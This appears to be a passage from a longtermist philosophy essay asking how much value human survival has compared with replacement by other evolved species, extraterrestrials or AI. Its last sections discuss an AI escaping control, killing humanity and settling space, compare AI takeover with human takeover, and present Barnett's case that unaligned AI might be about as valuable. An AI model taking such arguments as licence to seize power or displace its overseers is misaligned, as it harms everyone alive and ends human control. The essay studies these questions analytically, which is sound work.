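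Experiments suggest that an animal's way of life can matter more than its ancestry in determining whether it helps others. Judith Burkart and colleagues tested 24 groups from 15 primate species, including humans, with an apparatus that let an animal deliver food to the rest of its group but not to itself. The best predictor of helping was how much individuals other than the mother cared for the young. But according to *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014*, the researchers tested only one group in 11 of the 15 species, so some apparent differences between species could be due to unusual groups. *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid* also notes that all the species with extensive shared care, apart from humans, belonged to a single family of monkeys. That study extended the test to the azure-winged magpie, which also shares care of its young, and found the same willingness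 to help.

*Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality*, a study of parrots, also notes that evolutionary relationships don't explain which species help others in tests of prosociality. Traits that seem to belong together don't always occur together. Bonobos hardly ever kill their neighbours, but *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* reports that they didn't help in either of two standard tests.

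If sharing the care of young matters more for helpfulness than ancestry does, the descendants of magpies might be kinder to strangers than the descendants of chimpanzees, although chimpanzees are much closer relatives of ours. A similar brain would then be a poor guide to similar values, at least for helpfulness.

None of these animals can reflect on its values, so the experiments show only the motives that reflection would start from. Humans also start with a readiness to fight outsiders and favour relatives, and many people come to reject both. The studies make it likely that another lineage would start with different motives, but we can't infer from them whether its values would still differ from ours after reflection. Humans are the only species in which anyone has observed moral reflection, so the best available evidence comes from differences between human cultures.

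### Whether culture matters more than biology

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues studied these differences in experiments published in 2001. They had people in 15 small-scale societies play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. The average offer ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Offers tended to be higher in societies that traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation outside the family.

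In *The WEIRDest People in the World* (2020), Henrich argues that the impartial norms of modern Western societies, such as applying the same rules to strangers and relatives, owe much to an accident of religious history. From late antiquity, the western Church banned marriage between cousins and discouraged polygamy, which gradually broke up the clans that most people had relied on. Europeans then had to depend more on guilds, towns and other associations of unrelated people, where dealing impartially was an advantage. Henrich shows that populations with a longer history under the western Church have fewer cousin marriages and trust strangers more.

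He also describes a survey that asked managers whether they would lie in court for a friend who had hit a pedestrian while speeding. Over 90% in Canada, Switzerland and the United States said they would not, but most in Nepal, Venezuela and South Korea said they would. The historical explanation rests largely on correlations, and the countries differ in many other ways. But people with much the same genes clearly disagree about how impartial they should be.

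A common objection is that economic development would eventually have produced impartial norms even without the Church. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers both possibilities. The World Values Survey has found that as societies industrialise and then move to a knowledge economy, people become more secular and value self-expression more. But modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. South Korea's answers in the managers' survey count somewhat against the objection, because the country had already industrialised by then, but norms may take a few generations to catch up.

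Both explanations cause problems for the argument from shared origin. If impartial norms arose by accident, our descendants could lose them, and if development produces them, it may also produce them in any other species that industrialises. The argument needs a third explanation, in which development brings out impartial concern in humans because of a psychological trait that other lineages would lack. The sense of fairness that children show early in life is a reasonable candidate for that trait.

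In a simple model, disagreement between two sets of considered values is the sum of contributions from biology, culture and chance differences in how people reflect. Biology's share of the disagreement then depends heavily on the size of the cultural differences.

| Biology | Culture | Chance | Disagreement between two human cultures | Disagreement between humans and extraterrestrials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
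| 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 20 |

In the first row, extraterrestrials disagree with us five times as much as another human culture does, which is a strong reason to prefer a human future. In the last row, they disagree only about 5% more than another human culture does. Our descendants' culture a million years from now may be at least as foreign to us as any human culture today, so they would be hardly closer to us than the extraterrestrials. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument still supports preferring a human future in that case, but much more weakly.

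Ruse and Wilson would doubt the last row. In their account, inherited biases keep human cultures from diverging too far, as with the colour words, so culture's contribution should stay small as long as brains stay human. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some people to modify their own minds in a huge variety of ways, which would cause humans to start diverging from each other as well.

### If there are moral facts to find

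Evolutionary origin would matter less if *moral realism* were true and the moral facts were easy enough to find. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. If any careful reasoner can discover these truths, humans and extraterrestrials should come to agree on them, just as their mathematicians would agree about prime numbers.

Sharon Street set out the best-known evolutionary objection to realism about value in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She starts by claiming that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. For example, we think we should look after our children and return favours, and ancestors who felt this way left more descendants. Street then asks realists how that influence relates to the moral facts.

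If evolution's influence on our values is unrelated to moral truth, our values could have ended up close to that truth only by an extraordinary coincidence. Street argues that reflection can't fix this, because we test each value against others that evolution has also influenced. If the two are related, the obvious explanation is that recognising moral truths helped our ancestors survive. But biologists have a simpler explanation: people who care for their children have more surviving children, whether or not they morally ought to care for them. Ruse and Wilson had similarly argued that we would believe in right and wrong just as firmly if there were no moral facts.

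Street concludes that moral truths depend on the attitudes of the beings who make moral judgements. If so, an intelligent bee could reason perfectly and still have different reasons from ours.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer gave a realist reply in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012). They accept that evolution may explain away many moral beliefs, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. But they think one belief survives, Sidgwick's principle that each individual's good matters as much as anyone else's. Acting on it means helping strangers at the expense of relatives, which natural selection should have discouraged. They think we accept it because we can reason. Reasoning evolved because it was useful, but it also lets people discover things that don't help them have children, such as the theorems of advanced mathematics.

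Darwin had described something similar. As tribes joined into nations, he wrote, "the simplest reason" would tell people to extend their sympathies to all their fellow citizens, and then only an artificial barrier would keep them from including all nations. Sympathy might eventually reach every sentient being. If moral progress works this way, other lineages could go through it too, and would develop the kind of concern that protects the powerless.

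There are at least two problems with this reply. First, evolution or culture may explain the principle after all. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, offers a possible explanation, and argues that genes and culture together could have led people towards moral truth but probably didn't. Second, the principle may seem obvious only to animals like us. Humans think of individuals as having lives of their own, so they naturally generalise from "my good matters" to "everyone's good matters". A bee might think of the hive, rather than the individual, as having a life of its own. Its impartial principle would then be that every hive matters equally, and it could follow that principle fully while killing its brothers.

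Moral realism might even make our lineage more important. The philosopher Erik Wielenberg believes in objective moral truths. Utopia or Dystopia's *Would AI and Aliens be moral in a godless universe?* (2015) raises the concern that, on his account, recognizing those truths may depend on having evolved with pair bonds and shared care of children, so humans might be the only species that can do it. Wielenberg could reply that any intelligent species would need a similar upbringing. If that reply fails, a realist would have a strong reason to want humans in charge of the future.

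### Whether reflection would bring agreement

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would agree on what makes the future good, even under favourable conditions. They are writing about humanity's descendants, but their reasons apply at least as strongly to agreement between lineages.

They point out that people today agree mostly about things that are useful for many purposes, such as health and wealth. Someone who cares only about happiness and someone who cares about satisfying preferences both want to cure diseases. With far more advanced technology, the first might want to create minds that feel undifferentiated bliss and have hardly any preferences, which the second would find almost worthless. The honesty and fair dealing we might expect in a spacefaring civilisation are also useful for many purposes, so it could share them with us without sharing our ultimate aims.

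People also have strong reasons to conform. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, under heavy pressure from the American government, after its president reported a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done very little reflection so far, and small differences between their values may become very large as they do more.

Past moral progress is not much more reassuring. Even if it was real, it came about largely because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and argued their case. Chickens can't do any of those things, and humans kill about 200 million of them a day. In other lineages too, oppressed members might win better treatment this way, but animals that, like chickens, can't protest would have to depend on others' goodwill.

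MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that wide agreement is doubtful whether or not moral realism is true. If it is, the correct view may well strike most people as bizarre. They might learn it and not care, or avoid learning it because they don't want to change. Someone choosing a birthday present for their partner may suspect that after centuries of reflection they would give the money to strangers, and still buy the present. Superintelligent advisers wouldn't necessarily help, since people could choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do now.

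If realism is false, nothing outside people's own values would make those values converge. Even two people who both want to maximise happiness would have to agree on which experiences are the happiest and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. They would also have to agree on how to reflect, for example on how much to trust a strong intuition that conflicts with a simple theory. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why people who start from different intuitions would agree on all of this.

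Their argument is about exact agreement, however, and human survival can have an advantage without it. How large the advantage is depends on who would end up roughly in agreement:

| Who would roughly agree after reflection | Value of another lineage's future compared with a human one |
|---|---|
| Humans and other lineages | About the same, if both act on their conclusions |
| Humans, but not other lineages | Much lower |
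| Not even humans | Slightly lower, with both futures fairly poor |

Suppose someone gives these cases probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60%, and thinks the human future would be worth 100 in the first two cases and 10 in the third. They expect another lineage to do equally well in the first case, a fifth as well in the second and nine tenths as well in the third. H is 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46, and N is 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.6 × 9 = 29.4, so the expected value of the other lineage's future is about 64% of humanity's.

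Averaging the three ratios, weighted only by their probabilities, would give 78%. The difference arises because little is at stake when not even humans agree, so the other two cases count for more in the sum. This person sees only a one-in-five chance that humans would agree with each other but not with other lineages, yet that case accounts for almost all of the difference between H and N.

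## How close must a civilisation's values be for the outcome to be good?

Human descendants might share more of our considered values than any other lineage would and still create a future we would think poor. If two people guess the weight of a cow, the closer guess is a little better. If they guess the combination of a safe, someone who gets five digits out of six right is no better off than someone who gets four. The value of human survival depends on which of these the future resembles, as well as on which lineage comes closest to the right aims. (The "right" aims here are the ones we would have on reflection, or the objectively correct ones if there are any.)

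### Gradual and steep falls in value

Suppose the best future humanity could realistically achieve is worth 100 points, and count a civilisation's distance from the right aims in steps. Suppose also that another lineage is always one step further from those aims than humans are. Value could fall gradually, with each step subtracting 10 points, or steeply, with each step dividing the value by ten.

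For the chance of replacement, MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, gives rough figures. He thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived, and around 50% likely that extraterrestrials would otherwise settle our part of the universe. At 50% each, and if the two are independent, somebody replaces humanity 75% of the time. With p·s at 0.75, the gain from survival is:

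| Steps from the right aims (humans, others) | Fall | H | N | Gain from survival | Gain as a share of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | Gradual | 100 | 90 | 32.5 | 33% |
| 0, 1 | Steep | 100 | 10 | 92.5 | 93% |
| 1, 2 | Gradual | 90 | 80 | 30 | 33% |
| 1, 2 | Steep | 10 | 1 | 9.25 | 93% |
| 4, 5 | Gradual | 60 | 50 | 22.5 | 38% |
| 4, 5 | Steep | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 93% |

If the two lineages were equally good, the gain from human survival would be 25% of H. On the gradual picture, humans being one step closer raises the gain only to about a third of H. On the steep picture, the other lineage does only a tenth as well as humans, so replacement makes up for very little of the loss. But if humans are four steps away on the steep picture, both futures are worth almost nothing compared with the best one, and it hardly matters which happens.

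### Why the fall might be steep

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, gave an early statement of the steep picture in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claims that a future shaped by goals that don't inherit human values reliably and in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". For example, a mind with nearly all our values, but not our dislike of repetition, might replay one excellent experience until the end of time. Another might want the feeling of making discoveries or helping friends but not care whether the discoveries or friends were real. Yudkowsky thinks that losing any one of several values would remove almost all of the future's worth, but that this isn't true of every value. He would welcome a future full of strange beings with incomprehensible pleasures, as long as their values had developed from ours.

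These examples don't separate humans from other lineages as clearly as he suggests. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters might consider the endless replay close to ideal, so humans can disagree about whether the same future is nearly perfect or nearly worthless. Evolved species may also share more of our values than an arbitrary mind would. Pleasure and pain are useful for learning, so evolution would probably produce something like them elsewhere, though a taste for novelty seems less certain.

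"No Easy Eutopia", an essay in the *Better Futures* series by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that the value of the outcome falls steeply as a civilisation's values move away from the right ones, without assuming that human values are the right ones. The essay describes a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people are happy, free and at peace, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Most people would be delighted with this future, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think that one moral error, which the inhabitants might never notice, could deprive it of most of its possible value.

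A civilisation might make such an error by staying too small. If more happy lives make the world better, a civilisation that stays around one star wastes nearly all of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. It might also make a mistake in how it treats digital minds. If people own them as they own software, the great majority of the population could live much worse lives than necessary. But if digital minds have full voting rights, they could soon outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster if human values are especially important. Often, no choice is acceptable under every reasonable moral view.

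In an illustrative model, MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A future that does well on all but one factor can therefore still lose almost all its value. With five factors, the average future scores 0.03, and the best one in a thousand score about 0.48 or more.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to get one moral question right might be more likely to get the others right too. If all five factors always had the same score, the average would be 0.17 and about 13% of futures would score above 0.5. The fall would still be steep, but very good futures would be over a hundred times as common as they are with independent factors.

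Tyler John, who disputed Riché's similarity hypothesis, reaches a more extreme conclusion from what he calls power laws of value. He thinks that a few of the things people might want to create are many orders of magnitude more valuable than the rest. For example, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain could instead make 430 rat brains or the brains of a vast number of nematode worms, and one of these uses is probably far better than the others. Advanced technology would offer many more options, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the human brain, which people are fond of, were the best possible use of matter. John suggests the future might capture as little as 10⁻²⁰ of the value it could have had.

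He takes seriously the objection that, if morality depends on our own attitudes, those attitudes may not distinguish between thousands of exotic kinds of mind. If we would be equally content with any of them, a much wider range of values would be compatible with a good outcome than it seems.

### Which moral views make the target narrow

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one. How hard that is to achieve depends on how value adds up:

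| How value adds up | What a mostly great future needs |
|---|---|
| In proportion to resources, without limit | Most of the reachable galaxies, nearly all put to the most valuable use |
| With a limit on the value of the whole universe | Much the same, because humanity's part is too small for the limit to matter |
| With separate limits on the good and the bad that humanity adds | Almost nothing bad anywhere |
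| With one limit, applied to the good minus the bad that humanity adds | A moderate surplus of good over bad |

To understand the third row, suppose that a happy civilisation around one star gets halfway to the limit on good, and misery around one star gets halfway to an equal limit on bad. About 10²² stars are within reach. If humanity settles all of them and only one part in 10²² of what it creates is bad, that part amounts to one star's worth of misery, which is enough to cancel half of the greatest possible good.

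Only the last view in the table makes a mostly great future easy to reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this view implausible because it implies that tiny changes can make an enormous difference to how good the future is. A future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by galaxies of happiness, would be no better than extinction, but adding one happy star system would make it mostly great. If the view limits how good a future can be but not how bad, it may also favour human extinction, since a small chance of a terrible future outweighs a large chance of a near-perfect one. They note that it might not if extraterrestrials would settle the same space and be more likely than humans to make it terrible.

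The steep views also have strange implications. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure value by gambles, so a future is worth 10% of the best one if it is as good as a 10% chance of the best one and a 90% chance of extinction. Someone who accepts a steep view must therefore think that many futures that sound wonderful, even if guaranteed, are worse than a 60% chance of a near-perfect future and a 40% chance of extinction. Anyone who can't accept that has a reason to think value falls more gradually. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suspect that most people's moral views don't assign amounts of value to futures, in which case the argument doesn't apply to those views.

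### Surviving and flourishing

The first essay of the series combines two quantities:

**value of the future = Surviving × Flourishing**

*Surviving* is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. *Flourishing* is the expected value of the future if we do survive, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future (one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go). MacAskill puts Surviving above 80% and now puts Flourishing at 5–10%. He used to put Flourishing under 1%, then raised his estimate to nearly 10% after encountering some of the arguments for optimism.

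If the chance of survival is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk to survival would add 2 percentage points, while making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would add 72, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

Improving Flourishing offers the larger possible gain whenever Flourishing is the lower of the two numbers. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* acknowledges that the argument fails for people who think doom is very likely. Someone who put Surviving at 5% and Flourishing at 10% would see about twice as much to gain from improving Surviving as from improving Flourishing. A larger possible gain may also be harder to achieve, and MacAskill considers this the weakest point in his case. Nobody has yet shown how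 to reliably improve the distant future.

MacAskill and his co-author Philip Trammell argue that survival is worth less than it seems, because a civilisation that had to be saved from catastrophe may well be badly run. In their example, humanity is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and Flourishing at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and Flourishing at 1%. Average Flourishing is then 10%. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that humanity is badly run, and average Flourishing falls to 1.9%.

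It could also change the comparison with other lineages. If a replacement would achieve 9% of the best feasible future, and p·s is 0.75, extinction has an expected value of 6.75%, over three times what the rescue saved. But a narrow escape would be some evidence that other civilisations are also badly run, so N should probably be lower. The example also assumes a very strong link between a high risk of catastrophe and a poor future.

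One reader also objected to Forethought that the people in charge of AI must already be aiming at flourishing, so the problem can't be neglected. That seems too trusting, since a company can want its technology to do good without asking which of two population theories is right. Some people who commented on drafts of the series expected that, after reflecting, they would want others to get whatever they wanted. For someone with that preference, a civilisation's values could differ much more from their own and the outcome could still be good. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare these commenters to a six-year-old who is sure of staying best friends with a classmate forever, because both people may be unrecognisable after so much reflection. This is a reason to doubt that the preference would last, but it might if it never depended on the two people being alike.

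### A steep fall may not favour humans

If a future's value falls steeply as a civilisation's aims move away from the right ones, almost all value lies in the few futures that get very close to those aims. The comparison between lineages then depends on which is more likely to reach such a future, and starting with aims closer to the right ones may not help much.

Suppose humanity's eventual values fall somewhere on a bell curve centred one unit from the target, while another lineage's curve is centred two units away. Culture, chance and different ways of reflecting determine how spread out each curve is. If only an almost exact hit is worth anything, and p·s is 0.75, the results are:

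| Spread of eventual values (standard deviation, in units) | How much likelier humans are to hit the target | Gain from survival, as a share of H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 400 times | Over 99% |
| 1 | 4.5 times | 83% |
| 10 | 1.015 times | 26% |

In the last row, humans start twice as close but have hardly any advantage, because their descendants' values could end up almost anywhere. Yudkowsky's position therefore requires both that value falls steeply and that human values stay close to where they started or develop in a predictable direction.

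MacAskill and Moorhouse question the second assumption. They doubt that most people would agree on reflection, and think it more likely either that almost nobody would or that many humans, extraterrestrials and AIs all would. Neither possibility gives humans a large advantage. A steep fall is often a reason for wanting humans in charge, but if human values are also widely scattered, the conclusion is close to the view that all lineages are equally good.

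### Trade between groups with different values

Even if most people have the wrong aims, a minority with better ones might secure much of what matters through trade. For example, most people might want a happy, free society in the Milky Way, while a few want to create as much welfare as possible anywhere. If the majority kept the Milky Way and the minority took the other galaxies, both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups could also share resources, as when people who value bliss and people who value wisdom create a society whose members have both. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this kind of compromise is the most promising route to a mostly great future.

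Trade works best between groups that want different things. Two groups that both want every galaxy, for incompatible purposes, have little to offer each other. Extreme wealth might make such conflicts more common, because people who have everything they need may turn to unlimited desires, such as owning more galaxies than a rival. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists are about ten times as common among people with unlimited desires as in the whole population. On that guess, if one person in 1,000 is an altruist, altruists make up about 1% of the people competing for the distant galaxies, and only some of them will have the right aims.

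Trade also creates opportunities for threats. For example, a rival can demand resources from someone who cares about animals by threatening to torture animals. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats and use the rest perfectly. If good and bad count equally, the future is worth 98% of the best one. If bad counts 100 times as much, the future is worse than nothing. A small ruling group might also contain nobody with the right aims, and a majority could ban whatever the minority valued most.

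John sees trade as the best hope of capturing much of the value, though he doesn't expect ideal trade to happen by default. Multiplying the chance of ideal trade by the share of resources that people with the right aims would get gives a rough minimum for the value of the future. With a 5% chance and a 20% share, the minimum is 1% of the best feasible future, far more than 10⁻²⁰.

Trade does not require the traders to be human. A species that can build spacecraft must already be able to make agreements among strangers, so another lineage could have the institutions that trade needs. It would also need some members with roughly the right aims, which is more likely if its individuals think independently than if they are all alike.

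In this example, only resources under the control of such a minority produce anything of value. The minority controls 1% of resources among humans and 0.1% in another lineage, and trade allows any such minority to secure half of everything. With p·s again at 0.75:

| | H | N | Gain from survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade in either lineage | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Trade in both lineages | 50 | 50 | 12.5 |
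| Trade in both, but the other lineage has no such minority | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Trade makes human survival more valuable in every case. But if both lineages have a suitable minority, it also removes humanity's advantage, and the gain falls from over 90% of H to 25%. Human survival also matters because humans could bargain for human values with any extraterrestrials they met in space. After extinction, no one would represent those values unless some of the extraterrestrials happened to share them.

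### Is a good outcome more likely than not if humanity survives?

If value falls gradually as a civilisation's aims move away from the right ones, most human futures are probably better than nothing. At 10 points per step, a future becomes worse than nothing only when its aims are more than ten steps away. If few people want the exact reverse of what we value, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue, most human futures should be much closer than that. Someone with a suffering-focused view could still disagree, because even well-meant aims might allow some extreme suffering.

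On the steep picture, a mostly great future is unlikely. If surviving futures achieve 10% of the best feasible value on average, and none is worse than extinction, at most one in five can achieve at least half of the best feasible value. If the average is 5%, at most one in ten can. These proportions could be higher if some futures are worse than extinction, because those futures would pull the average down. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think a mostly great future is likely even if nothing prevents people from pursuing one.

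But a future can fall far short of mostly great and still be good. The common-sense utopia might achieve less than a billionth of what was possible, but it would contain 100 billion happy people. The steep picture doesn't require futures to be either excellent or worthless, and *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against such a sharp division. So a good outcome can be more likely than not even if a very good one is improbable.

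Whether a good outcome is more likely than not depends on what futures with the wrong aims usually contain. Yudkowsky expects them to be dull, with a value close to zero, so a small amount of suffering could make them bad overall. MacAskill tentatively gives suffering 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. A future with 5 units of happiness and 1 of suffering is worth +1 at the lower weight and −5 at the higher one. If most surviving futures were like that, a good outcome would be more likely than not at some of the weights he considers reasonable, but not at others.

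## Artificial intelligence as the lineage that replaces humanity

An artificial intelligence that escaped human control would start on Earth, with our factories, power stations and scientific knowledge, so it could replace humanity without waiting for evolution or travelling from another galaxy. If it displaced humanity and then expanded, it could reach almost everything humans would have reached. Both p and s would then be close to 1, and the gain from survival, H − p·s·N, would be close to H − N.

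The comparison then depends almost entirely on the AI's values. If H is 100 and p·s is 0.2, as it might be for another Earth species, raising N from 10 to 90 lowers the gain from survival only from 98 to 82. If p·s is 1, the same change lowers it from 90 to 10.

An AI might also kill everyone and then fail to expand. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it would probably settle space, but Riché assumes only a 50% chance in his calculations. Destroying humanity takes less ability than also running an industrial economy without people afterward, and developers may train AIs not to value their own survival.

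### Taking space from extraterrestrials

An expanding AI would occupy galaxies that extraterrestrials might otherwise settle, whereas a pandemic that killed everyone would leave those galaxies free. In this table, a future under human control is worth 100 and a future under the AI is worth 10. The last column uses Riché's estimates that extraterrestrials would take 84% of the resources humanity would have used, and use them 90% as well as humanity would.

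| What happens on Earth | Value if the universe is otherwise empty | Value if extraterrestrials are common |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep control and expand | 100 | 100 |
| An AI displaces humans and expands | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone dies and nobody expands | 0 | 76 |

Extinction by AI is slightly better than extinction by pandemic if the universe is otherwise empty, but far worse if extraterrestrials are common. Riché concludes that it could be worth reducing the chance that an *unaligned* AI, one that does not share human aims, ever reaches space, even if nobody can stop it from taking over the Earth. This conclusion depends on the same disputed decision theory as the 84% figure.

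Riché's similarity hypothesis does not extend to an unaligned AI, because it is about civilisations that might still succeed or fail at giving their AI good aims. Suppose half of them succeed, with futures worth 100, and half fail, with futures worth 0. If we don't know whether a civilisation will succeed, its future is worth 50 on average, but an unaligned AI is a known failure, so its future is worth 0.

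### How good an AI's future might be

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that people with nearly any moral view would prefer space settlement guided by human values to settlement by an AI with arbitrary values. Such an AI would probably not care how its digital workers felt.

The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the prospect of machines taking over from people and called them our "mind children". On that view, they are humanity's descendants, and we share in their success. But describing the machines as our children doesn't help us predict what they would do with the galaxies.

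Paul Christiano makes this objection with a different comparison. He thinks people who welcome any AI successor are comparing it to the children they raise, and that it would be just as accurate to compare it to the corporations they create. An automated soft-drinks company might spread through the universe maximising something like profit, and it is far from obvious that this would be good.

Christiano nevertheless takes the possibility of a good successor seriously. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* follows up his 2018 discussion of whether an unaligned AI might be valuable even by human standards. At the time, he guessed that an AI pursuing its own aims would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align it, though he said more thought could move the figure to 0% or above 90%. If p·s is 1, his guess makes N a quarter of H, so the gain from survival is 75% of H.

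Christiano's best candidate for a good successor is a civilisation that people produce by simulating evolution on a computer. Its members would be much like naturally evolved extraterrestrials, so Riché's reason for excluding AI from his pool would hardly apply to them. But Christiano calls the method implausible, and companies build AI very differently.

He also warns against confusing whether an AI's welfare matters with whether we should be happy with what it wants. A conscious AI could deserve kind treatment and still want to fill the universe with something worthless. The confusion could be harmful because developers may be able to make an AI seem sympathetic whatever its aims are.

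### Barnett's utilitarian argument

Matthew Barnett is more sympathetic to unaligned AIs. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he points out that a utilitarian who wants to maximize happiness or preference satisfaction has no special interest in human preferences. A person's desire for a luxury watch is no nobler than an AI's desire for a paperclip. If the AI is conscious and enjoys getting what it wants, its satisfaction counts too.

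Human control would therefore be better on this view only if it led to more conscious beings or better lives, and Barnett doubts that it would. He thinks consciousness may arise naturally in any sufficiently sophisticated mind, because it seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans. He also expects people in control of AI to spend most of their resources on their own consumption. Whether the AIs serving them were conscious would then depend mainly on whether conscious or unconscious AIs did the work more cheaply, as it would in a civilisation run by AIs.

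Few people share the utilitarian goal of filling the universe with happy beings. Most of the animals that humans bring into existence are raised for food, and people often prefer to leave natural habitats alone even where a utilitarian would intervene. Barnett concludes that, for a utilitarian with this goal, aligning AI could turn out to be good or bad, with no strong reason to expect either.

The weak point is the role of the few people who do want to create happiness. Suppose that minds designed to be happy produce 1,000 times as much happiness from the same energy as minds designed to work, and that altruists control 1% of resources in a human future. If ordinary economic activity produces 1 unit of happiness for each 1% of resources, the human future gets 99 units from ordinary activity and 1,000 from the altruists. An AI civilisation without altruists gets 100 units, about an eleventh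 as much. If altruists control 0.1% of the AI civilisation's resources, it gets about 200.

So N would be close to H only if AIs included about as many altruists as humans do, or if deliberate altruism mattered much less than in this example. Barnett thinks the first is possible. If AIs are conscious and learn moral ideas from human writing, some may care about the experiences of others, and they might even be more utilitarian than people.

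Barnett still thinks that aligning AI is valuable for people alive today. In his view, extinction by AI would be bad mainly because it would kill everyone alive at the time. He rejects the idea that preserving humanity matters beyond saving those people's lives, because he considers it speciesist. He notes that someone who holds that idea might delay a cure for ageing by 100 years, letting billions of people die, to make extinction one percentage point less likely.

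### What the comparison means for pessimists

For an expanding AI, the pessimist's threshold of 1/(p·s) is close to 1, so someone who thinks H is negative should favour human control if the AI would do even slightly more harm than humans would. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the AI to do more harm, and think pessimists have an especially strong reason to work on aligning AI.

Tomasik and DiGiovanni tentatively think that an unaligned AI might cause slightly less suffering than humans would. Some of the dangers that Tomasik associates with human settlement, such as spreading wildlife to other planets, come from interests that an AI might not have. An AI would also be less likely than a person to want revenge or enjoy cruelty. But an indifferent AI might find pain useful for controlling its workers, and would have no reason to look for a kinder design.

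Even if they are right, the difference is small. If human settlement is worth −10 and AI settlement −9, keeping humans in control makes the outcome worse by 1. If extinction would instead leave the universe empty, human survival makes the outcome worse by 10. A pessimist therefore has much less reason to regret preventing an AI takeover than preventing a deadly pandemic.

### Is an AI closer to us than an extraterrestrial would be?

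The argument from shared origin relies on human brains and human culture. An AI has no human brain, but if it learns from human writing, it absorbs far more of our culture than any extraterrestrial could. Barnett therefore expects even unaligned AIs to have preferences fairly similar to those implicit in their training data. Tom Davidson agrees in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), arguing that the world divides naturally into broad concepts that both people and AIs learn.

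The model that summed disagreement from biology, culture and chance shows how much this could matter. Suppose an AI fully adopts our culture's values, but its lack of a human body and brain separates it from us exactly as much as an extraterrestrial's biology would.

| Biology, culture, chance | Disagreement with another human culture | Disagreement with extraterrestrials | Disagreement with the AI |
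|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 1 | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| 2, 4, 4 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| 1, 10, 9 | 19 | 20 | 10 |

In the first row, learning from human culture hardly helps. In the other two rows, the AI is closer to us than people from another human culture are.

Both suppositions favour the AI. As Barnett acknowledges, it could learn human concepts without adopting human preferences, just as a historian can understand a medieval monk's values without sharing them. An extraterrestrial, like humans, would have evolved, probably in conditions where its success depended on how it treated relatives and partners. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* points out that evolutionary theory does not predict the behaviour of things like AIs, so the mechanisms behind evolved morality do not apply to them. If the AI adopts only half of our culture's values, and its origin counts twice as much as an extraterrestrial's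 biology, its disagreement in the middle row rises from 6 to 10, the same as the extraterrestrial's.

What developers reward may also matter more than what an AI reads. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes the concern that current methods produce strange drives that happen to earn high rewards in training. Davidson suggests that automatic scoring on tasks such as programming may reward a drive to make steady progress or avoid unnecessary work, or a dislike of clocks that show a task running late. An AI that took over with only these drives might do almost nothing of value with the galaxies. Davidson expects developers to reward kindness as well, so he thinks an AI that took over might waste much of the future but still create a great deal of value.

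People can influence this outcome in a way they can't influence extraterrestrials. Davidson suggests training a programming AI in a simulated company, where it deals with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grading how it treats them. This might make a takeover less likely and raise N if one happened.

### Human takeover and AI takeover

An AI that would seize control may be unlike the average AI, so Davidson compares an AI that takes over with a person or small group who uses AI to take over. Humanity still survives under a human dictator, so the possibility of a bad dictator lowers H.

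He thinks that a randomly chosen AI would meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person. Evolution favored selfishness in our ancestors whenever they could get away with it, whereas developers reward AIs for seeming helpful and kind, and can monitor them much more closely than society monitors people. However, a willingness to seize power is evidence of bad values in people and AIs alike.

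Suppose 90% of AIs and 70% of people have good values. Suppose also that, given the opportunity, 1% of the good ones in each group would seize power, along with 50% of the bad AIs and 10% of the bad people. Although AIs are more likely than people to have good values overall, only about 15% of the AIs that seize power would have them, compared with 19% of the people who do.

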